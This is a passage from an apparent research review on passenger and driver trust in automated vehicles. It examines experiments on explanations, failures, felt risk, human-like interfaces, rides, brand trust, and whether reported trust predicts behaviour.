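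More information raised trust only slightly in a newer and larger experiment. Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *Information vs situation*, used still images and a written story to show 206 people two drives. On the motorway, another car cut in and the AV braked hard. In the suburbs, the AV slowed to 20 km/h for no visible reason before a school appeared from behind some trees. Half the participants saw a simple display with navigation and speed, and the other half saw all the information the car was processing and the action it recommended.

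On the motorway, the fuller display raised average trust, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.17. This means that if you pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the fuller display will have the higher trust score about 59% of the time, ignoring ties. In the suburbs, the display made no significant difference to average trust, but it did raise trust and comfort in the scene where the car slowed down. An explanation should help most there, because the passenger can't see why the car is slowing down.

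The evidence for these effects is weaker than the p-values suggest. The p-values match those from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Ordinary two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.10 for the differences in average comfort and about 0.03 for the difference in average trust on the motorway.

Tanevska and colleagues also measured how much autonomy people would give the car by asking what they would do in each scene, from taking the wheel to checking their phone. More information made no significant difference in five of the six scenes. The drive mattered much more, and people gave the car less autonomy on the motorway. Trust was the same in the opening scenes of both drives and diverged only after the other car cut in, so the event seems to have mattered more than the type of road. As in the experiment on explanation errors, people's prior attitudes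 also mattered, and negative attitudes to AVs, measured by a questionnaire beforehand, correlated with trust at −0.54.

Explanations may reduce trust when the situation seems dangerous. Tanevska and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Ha and colleagues that compared no explanation, a simple explanation and a causal explanation, which attributed the car's action to a cause. When people perceived little risk, the causal explanation produced the highest trust and no explanation the lowest. When they perceived a lot of risk, the order reversed. A detailed account of a near miss may make passengers aware of a danger they hadn't noticed. These results suggest that designers should test explanations separately in calm and dangerous situations, although researchers recommended real-time explanations for everyone based on the survey of young adults.

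### When the car fails

In *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, by Rovira, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019), 86 younger adults and 52 people aged 65 or older each read eight short stories about a person using a self-driving car and rated their trust in the car from 1 to 7. The stories varied the car's reliability (it completed the trip in half of them and failed in the other half), the risk (slow or fast roads, light or heavy traffic), and whether the driver had a physical impairment, such as a broken foot.

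The paper reports the results as regression coefficients, which are easy to misread. The coefficient for reliability is 0.43, but this is only the effect in stories with low risk and an unimpaired driver. In other stories, the interaction terms have to be added. One of these also appears to have lost its minus sign. The table gives the three-way interaction as 1.365, which would put average trust in one story at 7.8 on a scale that ends at 7. With −1.365, all eight averages are possible, and their overall mean matches the one in the paper:

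| Risk | Driver | Trust if the car succeeds | Trust if the car fails | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Unimpaired | 5.30 | 4.87 | 0.43 |
| Low | Impaired | 5.26 | 4.06 | 1.20 |
| High | Unimpaired | 5.15 | 3.22 | 1.93 |
| High | Impaired | 5.08 | 3.75 | 1.33 |

Failure by the car lowered trust by an average of 1.22 points across the four situations, or about 0.7 standard deviations. Risk and the driver's impairment made almost no difference when the car succeeded. When it failed, high risk lowered trust by 1.65 points if the driver was unimpaired and by 0.31 if the driver was impaired.

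Rovira and colleagues write that trust was higher when the driver was impaired. They had predicted this because an impaired driver has more to gain from the car. But their coefficient for impairment is negative, and the averages in the table differ by only 0.1 points between impaired and unimpaired drivers. Some of their follow-up tests don't fit these averages either. For instance, they report that failure had no effect on trust when the driver was unimpaired, although the coefficients imply a drop of about 1.2 points.

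The large effect of failure is convincing, but the differences between the four failures are less convincing. Each combination had only one story, so any detail of that story could explain the difference. In the story with high risk and an impaired driver, for example, the car hit some road cones and then parked itself safely. Readers may have given the car credit for the safe stop, which is unrelated to the driver's impairment, a broken foot.

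Average trust did not differ significantly by age, but failure lowered it more among younger adults. Judging by the coefficients, their trust fell by about 1.4 points, compared with about 0.9 for older adults. This fits earlier research in which older people kept relying on faulty automation for longer. The groups also differed in other ways, since the younger adults were online workers and the older ones were volunteers living in the community.

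In the experiment, differences between people accounted for about 33% of the variation in trust ratings, and the changes to the stories accounted for about 20%. The second figure depends on how serious the failures in the stories were, and would presumably have been higher if the car had killed someone in one of them.

### Malfunctions and recovery

Trust usually also falls when people experience a failure in a simulator instead of reading about it. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (Mishler and Chen, 2023) reports an experiment with 122 participants in which trust dropped after both system malfunctions and takeover requests. Drivers may take a takeover request as a sign that the car can't cope, even though a Level 3 car is supposed to hand over control when it reaches its limits.

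*Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites earlier findings that both false alarms (unnecessary takeover requests) and misses (failures to request a needed takeover) reduce trust. Its own simulator experiment compared a car whose eight takeover requests were all valid with one that gave four false alarms and another that missed four of the eight events.

Trust can recover after a failure if the car then works properly. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had people take three drives in a simulated Level 3 car, the first with low risk, the second with high risk and the third with a failure early or late. Trust fell immediately after the failure but recovered fully over time. People also trusted the car less in the high-risk drive than in the low-risk one. The high-risk drive always came second, so boredom or growing familiarity could have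 contributed to that difference, though familiarity with a working car would normally raise trust.

Trust recovered within a single session, in which participants were in no real danger. It is unclear whether people would recover as quickly from a frightening failure on a real road, or get back into the car at all. Time alone doesn't necessarily help, since in Qu and colleagues' simulator experiments, drivers' trust had dropped when the researchers measured it again after four months.

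Some failures have no measurable effect on trust. In *Under pressure*, drivers of a simulated automated car experienced a ransomware attack and a screen failure, and their trust ratings did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.418). The test seems to have included only about 35 drivers, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Drivers may also have seen the broken screen as separate from the driving. If so, it's odd that wrong explanations lowered confidence in the driving so much. Perhaps passengers take a wrong explanation, but not a blank screen, as a sign of errors in how the car perceives the road.

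Malfunctions in the external displays that AVs use to signal to pedestrians also reduce trust. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* reports that pedestrians' trust in such a display rose from 4.75 to 5.32 after they used a reliable version, then fell to 4.04 after they experienced malfunctions. The fall was more than twice the rise. Older participants trusted the display more than younger ones did. These results concern a display outside the car, and pedestrians who distrust it can wait, an option passengers don't have.

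In their review *Trust in automated vehicles*, Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) argue that experiencing malfunctions and recovery from them is basic to how people learn to calibrate their trust. They recommend measuring experience by the range of situations a person has met, not only by distance travelled. On this view, someone who has taken fifty smooth robotaxi rides on dry streets may still have poorly calibrated trust, because they have never seen what the car does when something goes wrong.

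### How driving events shape felt risk

An AV can make passengers feel unsafe without failing, for instance by following another car too closely. He, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*. In the summer of 2023, they had 2,164 people watch six-second video clips of an AV on a simulated motorway and rate the most dangerous moment of each clip from 0 to 10. This produced 141,628 usable ratings of 105 events.

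In three of the four types of event, the researchers varied the distance to the other car (5, 15 or 25 metres), the speed (80, 100 or 120 km/h) and how hard a car braked. This table gives the share of the variation in ratings that each one explained, after accounting for the others:

| Event | Distance | Speed | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes hard | 32.1% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| A car merges in front and brakes hard | 16.9% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
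| The AV merges into traffic | 13.6% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

Distance mattered far more than speed or braking in all three, partly because of the design. The longest distance was five times the shortest, while the highest speed was only one and a half times the lowest. Braking also took place during only part of each event, whereas a short gap could affect many clips. All the gaps were short, since a car at 120 km/h covers 25 metres in 0.75 seconds, so the results can't show how much passengers would notice the difference between a safe gap and a very safe one.

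He and colleagues also estimated how felt risk changed from moment to moment. They assumed it rises quickly after a manoeuvre and fades more slowly, based on data from 25 people who had squeezed a pressure-sensitive handset during simulated drives. They then fitted a curve to each event so that its peak in every clip was close to the participant's rating. For nine simulator events set aside for testing, the estimated curves had an average correlation of 0.72 with the handset readings.

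Two clips with almost the same peak risk could feel very different overall. In one, the AV followed another car closely, and in the other, the car ahead braked suddenly. The estimated peaks were 5.4 and 5.1, but risk averaged 5.4 over the close-following clip and only 2.8 over the sudden-braking clip. A single rating of the worst moment would make the clips look nearly equal, although the passenger felt at risk throughout the close-following clip.

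The participants rated risk, not trust, and they watched clips on a screen, so they didn't feel the car brake. Since danger lowered trust in other experiments, longer following distances might well raise trust, perhaps more than gentler braking would. To test this, researchers would only need to add a trust question to the same clips.

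## Do the survey predictors raise trust when they are tested by experiment?

Some survey predictors do raise trust in experiments, but a factor's survey rank poorly predicts how much trust changes when researchers change that factor. Having ridden in an AV ranked only 20th as a predictor of trust among young adults, yet trust rose in several studies that measured it before and after a ride. The belief that AVs prevent crashes ranked 2nd. A short video about crashes changed trust a lot, but most of the difference disappeared after people watched an AV drive. Making the car seem more human had almost no effect on trust on average.

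### Why a strong predictor can be a weak lever

A survey can miss something that strongly affects trust and that a designer or campaigner could change. Suppose accurate explanations raise everyone's trust by one point on a seven-point scale. If all the respondents in a survey imagine the same car, its explanations are the same for all of them and can't account for any difference in their trust, so explanation quality would have an importance of zero. An experimenter who gave accurate explanations to a random half of passengers would find the full one-point difference.

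For a yes/no factor, the rule is simple if the model just adds up effects and the factor is unrelated to the others. Say the factor adds c to the prediction and a share p of people have it. Each person with the factor gets a SHAP value of c(1 − p), and each person without it gets −cp. The mean absolute SHAP value is then:

2p(1 − p)c

An experiment estimates only c, the factor's effect on trust, whereas the factor's importance in a survey also depends on how many respondents have it. If c is one point, the importance is 0.5 when half of respondents have the factor, 0.095 when 5% do, and zero when everyone or no one does.

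In their survey of young adults, Kaufman and colleagues deliberately left brands and technical details out of the description that everyone read. This made sense for comparing people, but it also held constant much of what a manufacturer could change. (Respondents may still have pictured somewhat different cars, so the importance of the car's features wouldn't be exactly zero.)

Even a belief that strongly predicts trust and does affect it can be a poor way to raise trust, because beliefs are hard to change. The high-trust and low-trust groups differed by only 1.1 points on a five-point scale in their belief that AVs can reduce crashes. If a leaflet raised this belief by 0.2 points, and each point of belief added 0.6 points of trust, trust would rise by only 0.12 points.

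### Human-like cars

Young adults who agreed more strongly that AVs make decisions as humans do also trusted AVs more, and this belief ranked 10th or 11th of 130 predictors. Kaufman and colleagues cautiously suggested trying more human-like communication for this reason. *How Does the Anthropomorphism of Automated Vehicles Shape Human Trust?*, a meta-analysis of 66 articles with 5,903 participants, found no significant difference in trust between human-like and plain interfaces, with a standardised mean difference (SMD) of 0.04. At that effect size, a random person who used the human-like version would trust the car more than a random person who used the plain one about 51% of the time.

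The average combines opposite effects for sound and sight. Human-like auditory features, such as a voice, went with more trust (SMD = 0.30), and human-like visual features went with less (SMD = −0.48). A random person given the human-like version would trust the vehicle more than a random person given the other version about 58% of the time for auditory features and 37% for visual ones. Passengers can listen to a voice while they watch the road, so its advantage may have little to do with seeming human. The meta-analysis also found no significant difference between superficial and deep human-likeness.

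Combining human-like features can produce less trust than using one alone. *Too Much Is as Bad as Too Little* (2025) describes an experiment with 84 people in four groups. The car called drivers by name, expressed emotions, did both or did neither. People whose car did both were more likely to see it as having experiences than those whose car did only one. But they showed less trust in their behaviour than the emotion-only group, found the car less useful than either single-feature group did, and had less intention to use it than the name-only group. With about 21 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.9 standard deviations or more, so chance probably partly determined which comparisons were significant.

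None of this contradicts the survey, because a belief about how a car decides is different from a reaction to how it talks. The survey statement is about decisions such as whether to slow for a child near the kerb, as a careful driver would. A warm voice does not change those decisions, and a passenger can enjoy it while thinking that the car drives like a machine.

*A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) reports interviews with 18 robotaxi users, whose complaint was about the driving. They wanted robotaxis to anticipate other road users more as people do. One problem they described was that another vehicle may cut in while the robotaxi hesitates. A fair test of the survey predictor would vary this aspect of the driving and keep the voice and screen the same. The meta-analysis is therefore evidence against the general advice to make communication more human-like, but not against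 the survey finding that prompted it.

### Riding in an AV

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, took 30 people who had never been in an AV on a 40-minute ride through Guangzhou in a driverless commercial taxi. Their trust rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13).

Part of that rise may come from a change in wording. Before the ride, people rated "I would feel safe in the autonomous vehicle", and afterwards "I felt safe in the autonomous vehicle". Four of the six statements changed like this, from what people expected to what they had just experienced. A rise of about 1.1 points on those four, with no change in the other two, would produce the full 0.74-point rise.

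The rise was larger among drivers in Germany. Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023), in *Acceptance and Trust*, had 30 people try a Mercedes with a Level 3 system in real motorway traffic, where it drives at up to 60 km/h behind another car. Trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12 out of 7, and mistrust fell from 2.55 to 2.03. (The paper gives an effect size of 1.13 for trust, but its own formula yields about 1.47. The published figure seems to use the spread of individual changes instead.)

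The German drivers also rated the car as easier to use after the ride (5.57 before and 6.29 after). Ease of use ranked 3rd among the predictors for the young adults, so a ride seems to change at least one of the beliefs that ranked above riding experience. Perceived safety didn't change significantly (4.43 before and 4.70 after).

Trust also rose among older people. *Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America* reports more trust and less suspicion among 85 older adults after a shuttle ride. In *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults’ Autonomic Arousal*, average trust rose from 7.11 to 9.22 out of 10 over several autonomous journeys. It was still 9.16 after an unexpected stop, so a surprise doesn't always lower trust much.

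Even encountering AVs as a pedestrian may raise trust. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) had 33 people spend 20 minutes repeatedly crossing a road used by robotaxis, and their trust rose. How safe people felt about crossing in front of AVs predicted their trust after the experiment more strongly than their trust before it. Chang and colleagues suggest that the experience reinforced people's earlier impressions. But participants answered the questions about crossing only after the experiment, together with the second set of trust questions. Answers usually agree better when people give them in the same sitting, and this is enough to explain the pattern.

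The Guangzhou, German and pedestrian studies had no control groups. Participants may have reported more trust because they could easily guess that the researchers hoped for a rise, and in Guangzhou two experimenters sat in the car with them. Answering the questions twice is a less likely explanation for the rise, because Kaufman and colleagues also measured general trust twice in the explanation-error experiment and found no significant change. However, the errors in that experiment might have cancelled out a small rise. A randomised test would need only about 65 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.7 standard deviations.

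The effect of a good first ride may also fade. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* followed people over five drives with driver assistance. Average trust rose slightly during each of the first four drives and fell a little between them, but people still started the fourth drive with clearly more trust than they had at the start of the first. Trust fell during the fifth drive, in which the system failed. A survey question about whether someone has ever ridden in an AV groups good and bad rides together, so their effects partly cancel.

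The low survey rank of ride experience and the rise in trust after rides therefore conflict less than they seem to. If a ride adds 0.74 points of trust and 5% of respondents have had one, its mean absolute SHAP value is about 0.07 points. If half of them have, as might happen in a city where robotaxis are common, the value is 0.37 points, about five times as high, even though the effect of a ride is the same.

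### Information about risks and benefits

*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to a randomised test of the top survey predictors. Two of the researchers, Yang and Zhou, also worked on the American survey in which benefit and risk ranked first and second. The researchers randomly divided 70 people into three groups. One group was told that self-driving vehicles have more crashes than human drivers, 9.1 per million miles compared with 4.1. Another was told that self-driving vehicles could remove the human error behind 94% of serious crashes. Both groups also watched a matching video, and the third group got no information.

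The information had a large immediate effect on trust, with group membership accounting for about 43% of the variation. If the three groups' mean trust scores were evenly spaced, the two informed groups differed by about two standard deviations.

Everyone then watched recordings of two real AV rides, in random order. In one, the car drove without a fault. In the other, it couldn't get through roadworks, received wrong guidance from remote staff and didn't explain clearly what was happening. This table gives average trust out of 7 after each recording:

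| What people had learned beforehand | After the faulty ride | After the faultless ride |
|---|---|---|
| AVs crash more often | 3.22 | 5.12 |
| Nothing | 3.39 | 5.18 |
| AVs could prevent crashes | 3.49 | 5.35 |

The information now made a difference of only about 0.25 points between the top and bottom rows, compared with about 1.85 points for driving quality. Avetisyan and colleagues report no significant effect of the information at this stage (p = 0.745) and conclude that trust may depend more on experience than on prior beliefs.

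That p-value somewhat understates the effect of the information. The statistical model adjusted for the trust people reported straight after the videos. If the videos affected later trust through that earlier trust, the adjustment removed the effect the researchers were looking for. The averages in the table don't have this problem, and they are in the expected order in both columns, so a small lasting effect is quite possible. It would be only about a seventh the size of the effect of the driving. Perceived risk after the rides, which the researchers analysed without this adjustment, didn't differ significantly between the groups either (p = 0.555).

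It is also unclear whether the videos worked by changing beliefs about risk. The researchers checked the videos' effect by asking about trust, and asked about perceived risk only after the rides. People who have just learned that AVs crash more than twice as often as human drivers can also guess which answer the researchers expect.

The survey and experimental results are consistent for people who have not yet seen an AV drive, which includes most survey respondents. These people rely almost entirely on their beliefs about crashes, so safety information could matter a good deal to someone deciding whether to take a first ride, and much less to someone who has just finished one.

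### Knowledge and practice

Both American trust surveys linked knowledge of AVs to more trust, but the meta-analysis *Users' acceptance of private automated vehicles* found in other survey evidence that people who knew more about AVs had less intention to use them. Intention to use AVs isn't the same as trust in them, but it would be odd for knowledge to reliably raise one and lower the other.

The results are probably mixed because trust depends on what people know about AVs, while surveys measure how much they know or think they know. In the experiment by Avetisyan and colleagues, both informed groups learned something about AVs, but their trust moved in opposite directions. The effect of a campaign to raise knowledge therefore can't be predicted without knowing what the campaign will say.

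Interactive practice may raise trust more than watching a video. *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020) compared several ways of preparing people for an automated car that would later fail. People who had practised interactively, including in virtual reality, trusted the car more after its first failure than those who had watched a video or had no preparation. Their trust stayed about the same from then until the last failure.

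Trust is well calibrated when it matches the car's reliability. Steady trust can be too high, so the paper's description of this steadier trust as better calibrated doesn't quite follow. Still, people who have learned when a car is likely to fail have less reason to be surprised when it does.

One robotaxi user in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* trusted the cars because the user knew the limits of their driving algorithms and the roads on which they work well. Such knowledge should raise trust on those roads and lower it elsewhere. The person's trust might become much more accurate while its average level hardly changed, and a survey question about AVs in general would miss the improvement. Surveys and experiments on knowledge and trust have therefore mostly measured different things.

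### Trust in the company behind the car

All three questions on institutional trust were among the young adults' top 20 predictors. In *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust*, Cui, Tu and Itoh (2023) studied trust in car brands, a narrower form of institutional trust. They asked 206 Japanese drivers how much they trusted each of nine brands, and how much they would trust a fully automated (Level 5) car from each. The two ratings correlated at 0.65.

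That correlation seems to pool all nine pairs of ratings from every driver, so it is partly due to some people rating everything highly. Comparing the brands within each person removes this general tendency to rate high or low, and brand then explained 10% of the remaining variation in trust in the imagined cars. Trust averaged 4.75 out of 7 for the most trusted brand and 3.15 for the least trusted, a gap of 1.6 points. Trust in their imagined cars averaged 3.91 and 3.08, a gap of about 0.8.

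This part of the study is close to an experiment because the researchers presented the brand names in random order and described the same level of automation each time. The names clearly affected the ratings. However, people rated each brand just before its car, which encourages consistent answers, and the study didn't try to change anyone's trust in a brand.

In a second survey, 103 drivers listed the words that brand names brought to mind. They could think of few for the least trusted brand. They listed about as many for another brand as for the two most trusted ones, but nearly a quarter of the words for that brand concerned recent unethical events. Trust in its imagined car was only middling, at 3.36. With so few brands, this is only a hint that a scandal can cancel out the advantage of being well known.

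Cui and colleagues also cite an experiment by Forster and colleagues, in which information about a car's high reliability raised trust but brand reputation had no effect. So brand may matter most when people know little else about the car, as in the Japanese survey, which asked about a car that didn't yet exist.

There is less evidence about the role of government. Users in the robotaxi interviews said they trusted the cars partly because the state oversees them, and they had more trust in cars that had been tested in stages, with safety operators on board at first. But the explanation-error experiment suggested that people can be poor judges of what shapes their trust. A better test would randomly vary whether people learn that a regulator has approved the car.

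### How the survey and experimental results compare

The ranks in this table come from the survey of young adults.

| Predictor | Survey rank | When researchers changed something related | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVs reduce crashes | 2 | Information about crashes moved trust strongly, but only slightly after people had watched an AV drive | Agree before people see the car, conflict afterwards |
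| Trust in technology companies and carmakers | 8, and 10 or 11 | Trust in an imagined car differed by up to 0.8 points out of 7 between brands | Agree in direction, but no study raised trust in a company |
| AVs decide as humans do | 10 or 11 | Human-like interfaces had almost no average effect (SMD 0.04) | Measure different things |
| Knowing what AVs are for | 13 | Interactive practice kept trust higher after failures than a video did | Measure different things |
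| Having ridden in an AV | 20 | Trust rose after rides, by 0.74 and 1.28 points out of 7 in two studies | Seem to conflict, largely because few people have ridden |

The ride studies are the least well controlled of these, so the rises of 0.74 and 1.28 points may be overestimates. Even so, a factor's rank doesn't show how much changing it could raise trust.

None of these experiments set out to change how easy the car is to use, how much fun it is, or how worried people are about losing control, which ranked 3rd to 5th among the survey predictors. The worry about losing control would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give a random half of robotaxi passengers a button that makes the car pull over, then compare the two groups' trust, including among people who never press it.

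## Do people act on the trust they report?

People who report more trust in AVs are more likely to say they would use one, but reported trust only weakly predicts what people do. In studies of many kinds of automation, trust and actual use correlate at about 0.15 on average. Drivers who trust an automated car more tend to watch the road somewhat less. Whether someone takes a robotaxi also depends on the fare, whether a service operates nearby and how they feel about the alternatives.

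### From trust to intention

In *What drives people to use automated vehicles?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2021) combined 36 studies of AV acceptance. They added trust and perceived risk to the technology acceptance model, a theory that people adopt technology they find useful and easy to use. Trust contributed most to acceptance, followed by usefulness and perceived risk, and then ease of use.

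Trust also came first in every subgroup, whether the researchers divided the studies by continent, level of automation or age. The other factors were less consistent. Perceived risk was significant in only three subgroups (America, full automation and middle-aged people), and ease of use was significant in every subgroup except those three. Ease of use may have come last in this analysis because it works mainly through trust, since it ranked third among the predictors of trust in the survey of young adults.

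The meta-analysis of 36 studies suggests that building trust could be the most useful way to improve acceptance. But both are self-reported, usually in the same questionnaire, so common-method bias could inflate the link between them, and pooling studies that share this bias doesn't remove it.

Intentions and use may also have different causes. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) describes a Chinese study by Wei and colleagues in which usefulness, enjoyment and value for money affected people's intention to use robotaxis. Actual use depended on expected ease of use and the influence of other people.

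### From trust to behaviour

Patton's (2023) dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected studies that measured trust with questions and use by observation. Switching the automation on or following its advice counted as use. The 25 correlations, from ten studies, ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15, so trust explained about 2% of the variation in use. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 55% of people with above-average trust would also be above average in use, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

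Where people look is a slightly better indicator of trust. Patton's average correlation between trust and watching the automation was −0.31. That average gives a group of six people the same weight as a group of 35 drivers, and weighting by group size makes it −0.27. The drivers took part in a 2016 study by Hergeth and colleagues, which found correlations of −0.25 and −0.27. With only 35 people, neither figure is significantly different from zero, although Walker and colleagues describe the study as showing a strong relationship.

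*Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* found links of a similar size among pedestrians. People with more trust looked less at approaching AVs while crossing the road, with correlations between −0.23 and −0.34 depending on how aggressively the cars drove. However, *Measurement of Trust in Automation* points out that gaze indicates trust only when trust affects where people look, and a passenger may look at the road because they are bored or carsick.

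Trust and behaviour also change together when the drive becomes more dangerous. In the simulator experiment by Ebinger and colleagues, 40 drivers of a Level 3 car could watch YouTube videos while the car drove. The high-risk drive had heavy rain, poor visibility and slight swerves, and drivers believed that half their pay depended on how well that drive went.

| Average per driver | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
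|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

These changes are large, but they don't establish that lower trust made people take over. A swerve could make a driver both grab the wheel and report less trust, without either response causing the other. The averages also can't show whether the drivers whose trust fell most took over most.

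In the drive with an early failure, drivers seem to have gone back to their videos before their trust had fully recovered. The mismatch between trust and behaviour was clearer in a colour-identification task. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) gave one group an aid whose accuracy rose from 50% to 100% and another group an aid whose accuracy fell by the same amount. People's use of the aid followed its accuracy, but trust did not differ between the groups. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, the published version of the dissertation review, Patton and Wickens (2024) found instead that higher reliability raised trust twice as fast as it raised use.

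### Trust compared with the alternative

One reason for the weak link is that people choose between using the automation and doing the task themselves. In Patton's own experiments, which involved managing a warehouse and detecting hostile ships, people used automation more when they trusted it more and had less confidence in themselves. Two drivers might both rate their trust in a car at 5 out of 7, but the one who feels less able to handle an icy road is more likely to let the car drive. The explanation-error experiment fits this pattern, since people were more willing to rely on the AV in scenes they considered difficult to drive.

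Robotaxi passengers compare the ride with taking a bus or being driven by another person. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* reports a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents from February to May 2026. Among women, 21% considered driverless services safe from harassment or crime, while 13% said the same of services with a driver, such as Uber. Among men, the figures were 25% and 23%. A woman travelling alone at night could therefore reasonably choose a Waymo even if she doubts its driving.

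Residents rated AVs lower when asked about accidents. Only 9% considered them safe, compared with 12% for Uber and similar services (not a significant difference) and 27% for private vehicles. The accident question seems to get low ratings for every mode of transport. *Mobility & Sustainability Tracking Report, Waves 1-6* (Thomas and Sandlin, 2026) reports that 77% of residents consider private vehicles safe when the question doesn't specify accidents.

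### Riders and non-riders

About 5% of the Los Angeles residents, or about 64 people in the sample, had used a driverless taxi in the past year, while 28% had used a service with a driver. The sample is better than those of the two trust surveys because the researchers recruit panel members by postal address, lend tablets to people without internet access and weight the answers to match the county's adults. Riders were more likely to be under 40 and to have a degree, even after adjusting for income. The USC Schaeffer Center doesn't report riders' safety ratings separately, so the survey doesn't show whether riders trust the cars more than non-riders do.

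Even so, the totals show that a good opinion of AVs is not enough to make someone ride. Even if every rider were among the 9% who consider AVs safe from accidents, at least four in nine of that group would not have ridden in the past year. The gap is larger nationally. *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* (Batur and Pendyala) found that 24.7% of US adults would be comfortable riding alone in an AV, but only about 7% had ever been in one. More than 70% of the comfortable group had therefore never ridden, and most of them probably live where no service operates.

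Riders are also more likely than other people to belong to groups that tend to be comfortable with AVs. In the national survey, 18.1% of people with a graduate degree had ridden in an AV, compared with 3.1% of those with some college or an associate degree. The rate was 12.8% among people aged 25 to 44 and 1.1% among those 65 and older. It was 10.2% for men and 4.1% for women.

Even if riding in an AV had no effect on comfort, differences in education alone could make riders more comfortable than non-riders. Suppose 15% of adults have a graduate degree, and that half of them are comfortable with AVs and 18% have ridden in one. Suppose also that 20% of all other adults are comfortable and 5% have ridden. These invented figures nearly reproduce the survey's totals. With them, 32% of riders and 24% of non-riders would be comfortable. That 8-point gap is much smaller than the 35-point gap in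 Bishop's report, but differences in age, income, sex and enthusiasm for technology would add to it.

In late 2025, Deng and He interviewed 18 robotaxi riders aged 19 to 29 who lived in Chinese cities. Most had taken their first ride because of low prices, friends' recommendations or curiosity, rather than trust in the technology. One said that a trip costing about 30 yuan by taxi cost seven or eight by robotaxi.

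Some people rode in robotaxis despite serious doubts. One man who had taken two or three trips was uneasy about handing his fate to something lifeless, and said he was less likely to choose a robotaxi when travelling with others. A woman who had ridden twice said she felt helpless because she couldn't intervene if something went wrong. On her second trip, she didn't understand a dashboard message about a lost sensor.

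Repeat rides are harder to interpret. A man with more than 100 trips said his early worries about lost signal or an empty battery had faded as nothing went wrong. Riding may have built his trust, or he may have kept riding because he was fairly relaxed to begin with. The study interviewed only people who had ridden in the past six months, so it left out those who had given up earlier or had never ridden. Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring passengers' trust after a first ride and then checking an operator's records to see who came back.

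### Can a car detect trust from a passenger's face?

If people don't always act on the trust they report, it might be better for a car to measure their reactions directly. Walker, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity* that drivers who reported more trust watched the road less and had lower skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The two signals together predicted reported trust better than either alone.

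*TRUCE-AV* (Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for this kind of prediction. In a simulator, 31 people took two drives of 11 to 12 minutes in a fully autonomous car, with events such as wildlife crossing the road and heavy rain. Participants rated their trust 17 times in total on a scale from 1 to 10 and continuously indicated discomfort by pressing a lever. A wristband-style sensor measured heart rate, a camera tracked gaze, and software estimated seven emotional states from the face.

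The team trained models to predict the exact trust rating from ten seconds of these signals:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.4% |
| XGBoost | 82.6% |
| K-nearest neighbours | 78.8% |
| Neural network | 51.7% |
| Logistic regression | 26.1% |

In a SHAP analysis of the random forest, the facial emotion estimates mattered most and heart rate least. The 94.4% result probably doesn't show that a car could estimate a new passenger's trust.

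The way the team produced its examples may have inflated the model's score. The team estimated trust between ratings by drawing a straight line from one rating to the next, then took a new ten-second window every tenth of a second. This turned at most 527 ratings into more than 400,000 examples, and neighbouring windows shared 9.9 of their ten seconds. The paper describes five-fold cross-validation but doesn't mention keeping each person's data in a single fold. If the team assigned windows to folds at random, 96% of test windows would have had an immediate neighbour in the training data, from the same person and usually with the same trust rating. The model could then score well by matching test windows to nearly identical training windows.

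The ranking of the models supports this explanation. K-nearest neighbours, which copies the answers of the most similar training examples, did three times as well as logistic regression, which doesn't store them. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the difference to complex relationships between bodily signals and trust. In the two large trust surveys, however, logistic regression came within two and a half points of the best model.

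It is harder to explain why the models accounted for at most 17% of the variation in discomfort, even though discomfort and trust correlated at −0.73 in the first drive. Overlapping windows should have made discomfort easy to predict too, so the team may have split that data differently. For a fair test, researchers could train the models on about 25 people and test them on the other six. To test models for a car that learns its owner's reactions, they could instead train on each person's first drive and test on the second.

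Even a model that passed those tests would predict only reported trust, because the ratings are used as the correct answers. Predicting whether a passenger will press a stop button would require data on people pressing it.

### When more trust is the wrong goal

Trust can be too high as well as too low, and the consequences depend on what the person in the car has to do. This table follows the distinctions that Walker and colleagues draw between levels of automation, with some likely consequences:

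| Person | Their task | Too little trust | Too much trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver of a Level 2 car | Watch the road throughout | Leaves useful features off | Stops watching and misses an error |
| Driver of a Level 3 car | Take over when the car asks | Watches constantly and gains little | Is slow or unprepared to take over |
| Passenger in a driverless taxi | None | Avoids the service, even if it is safer | Ignores safety instructions |

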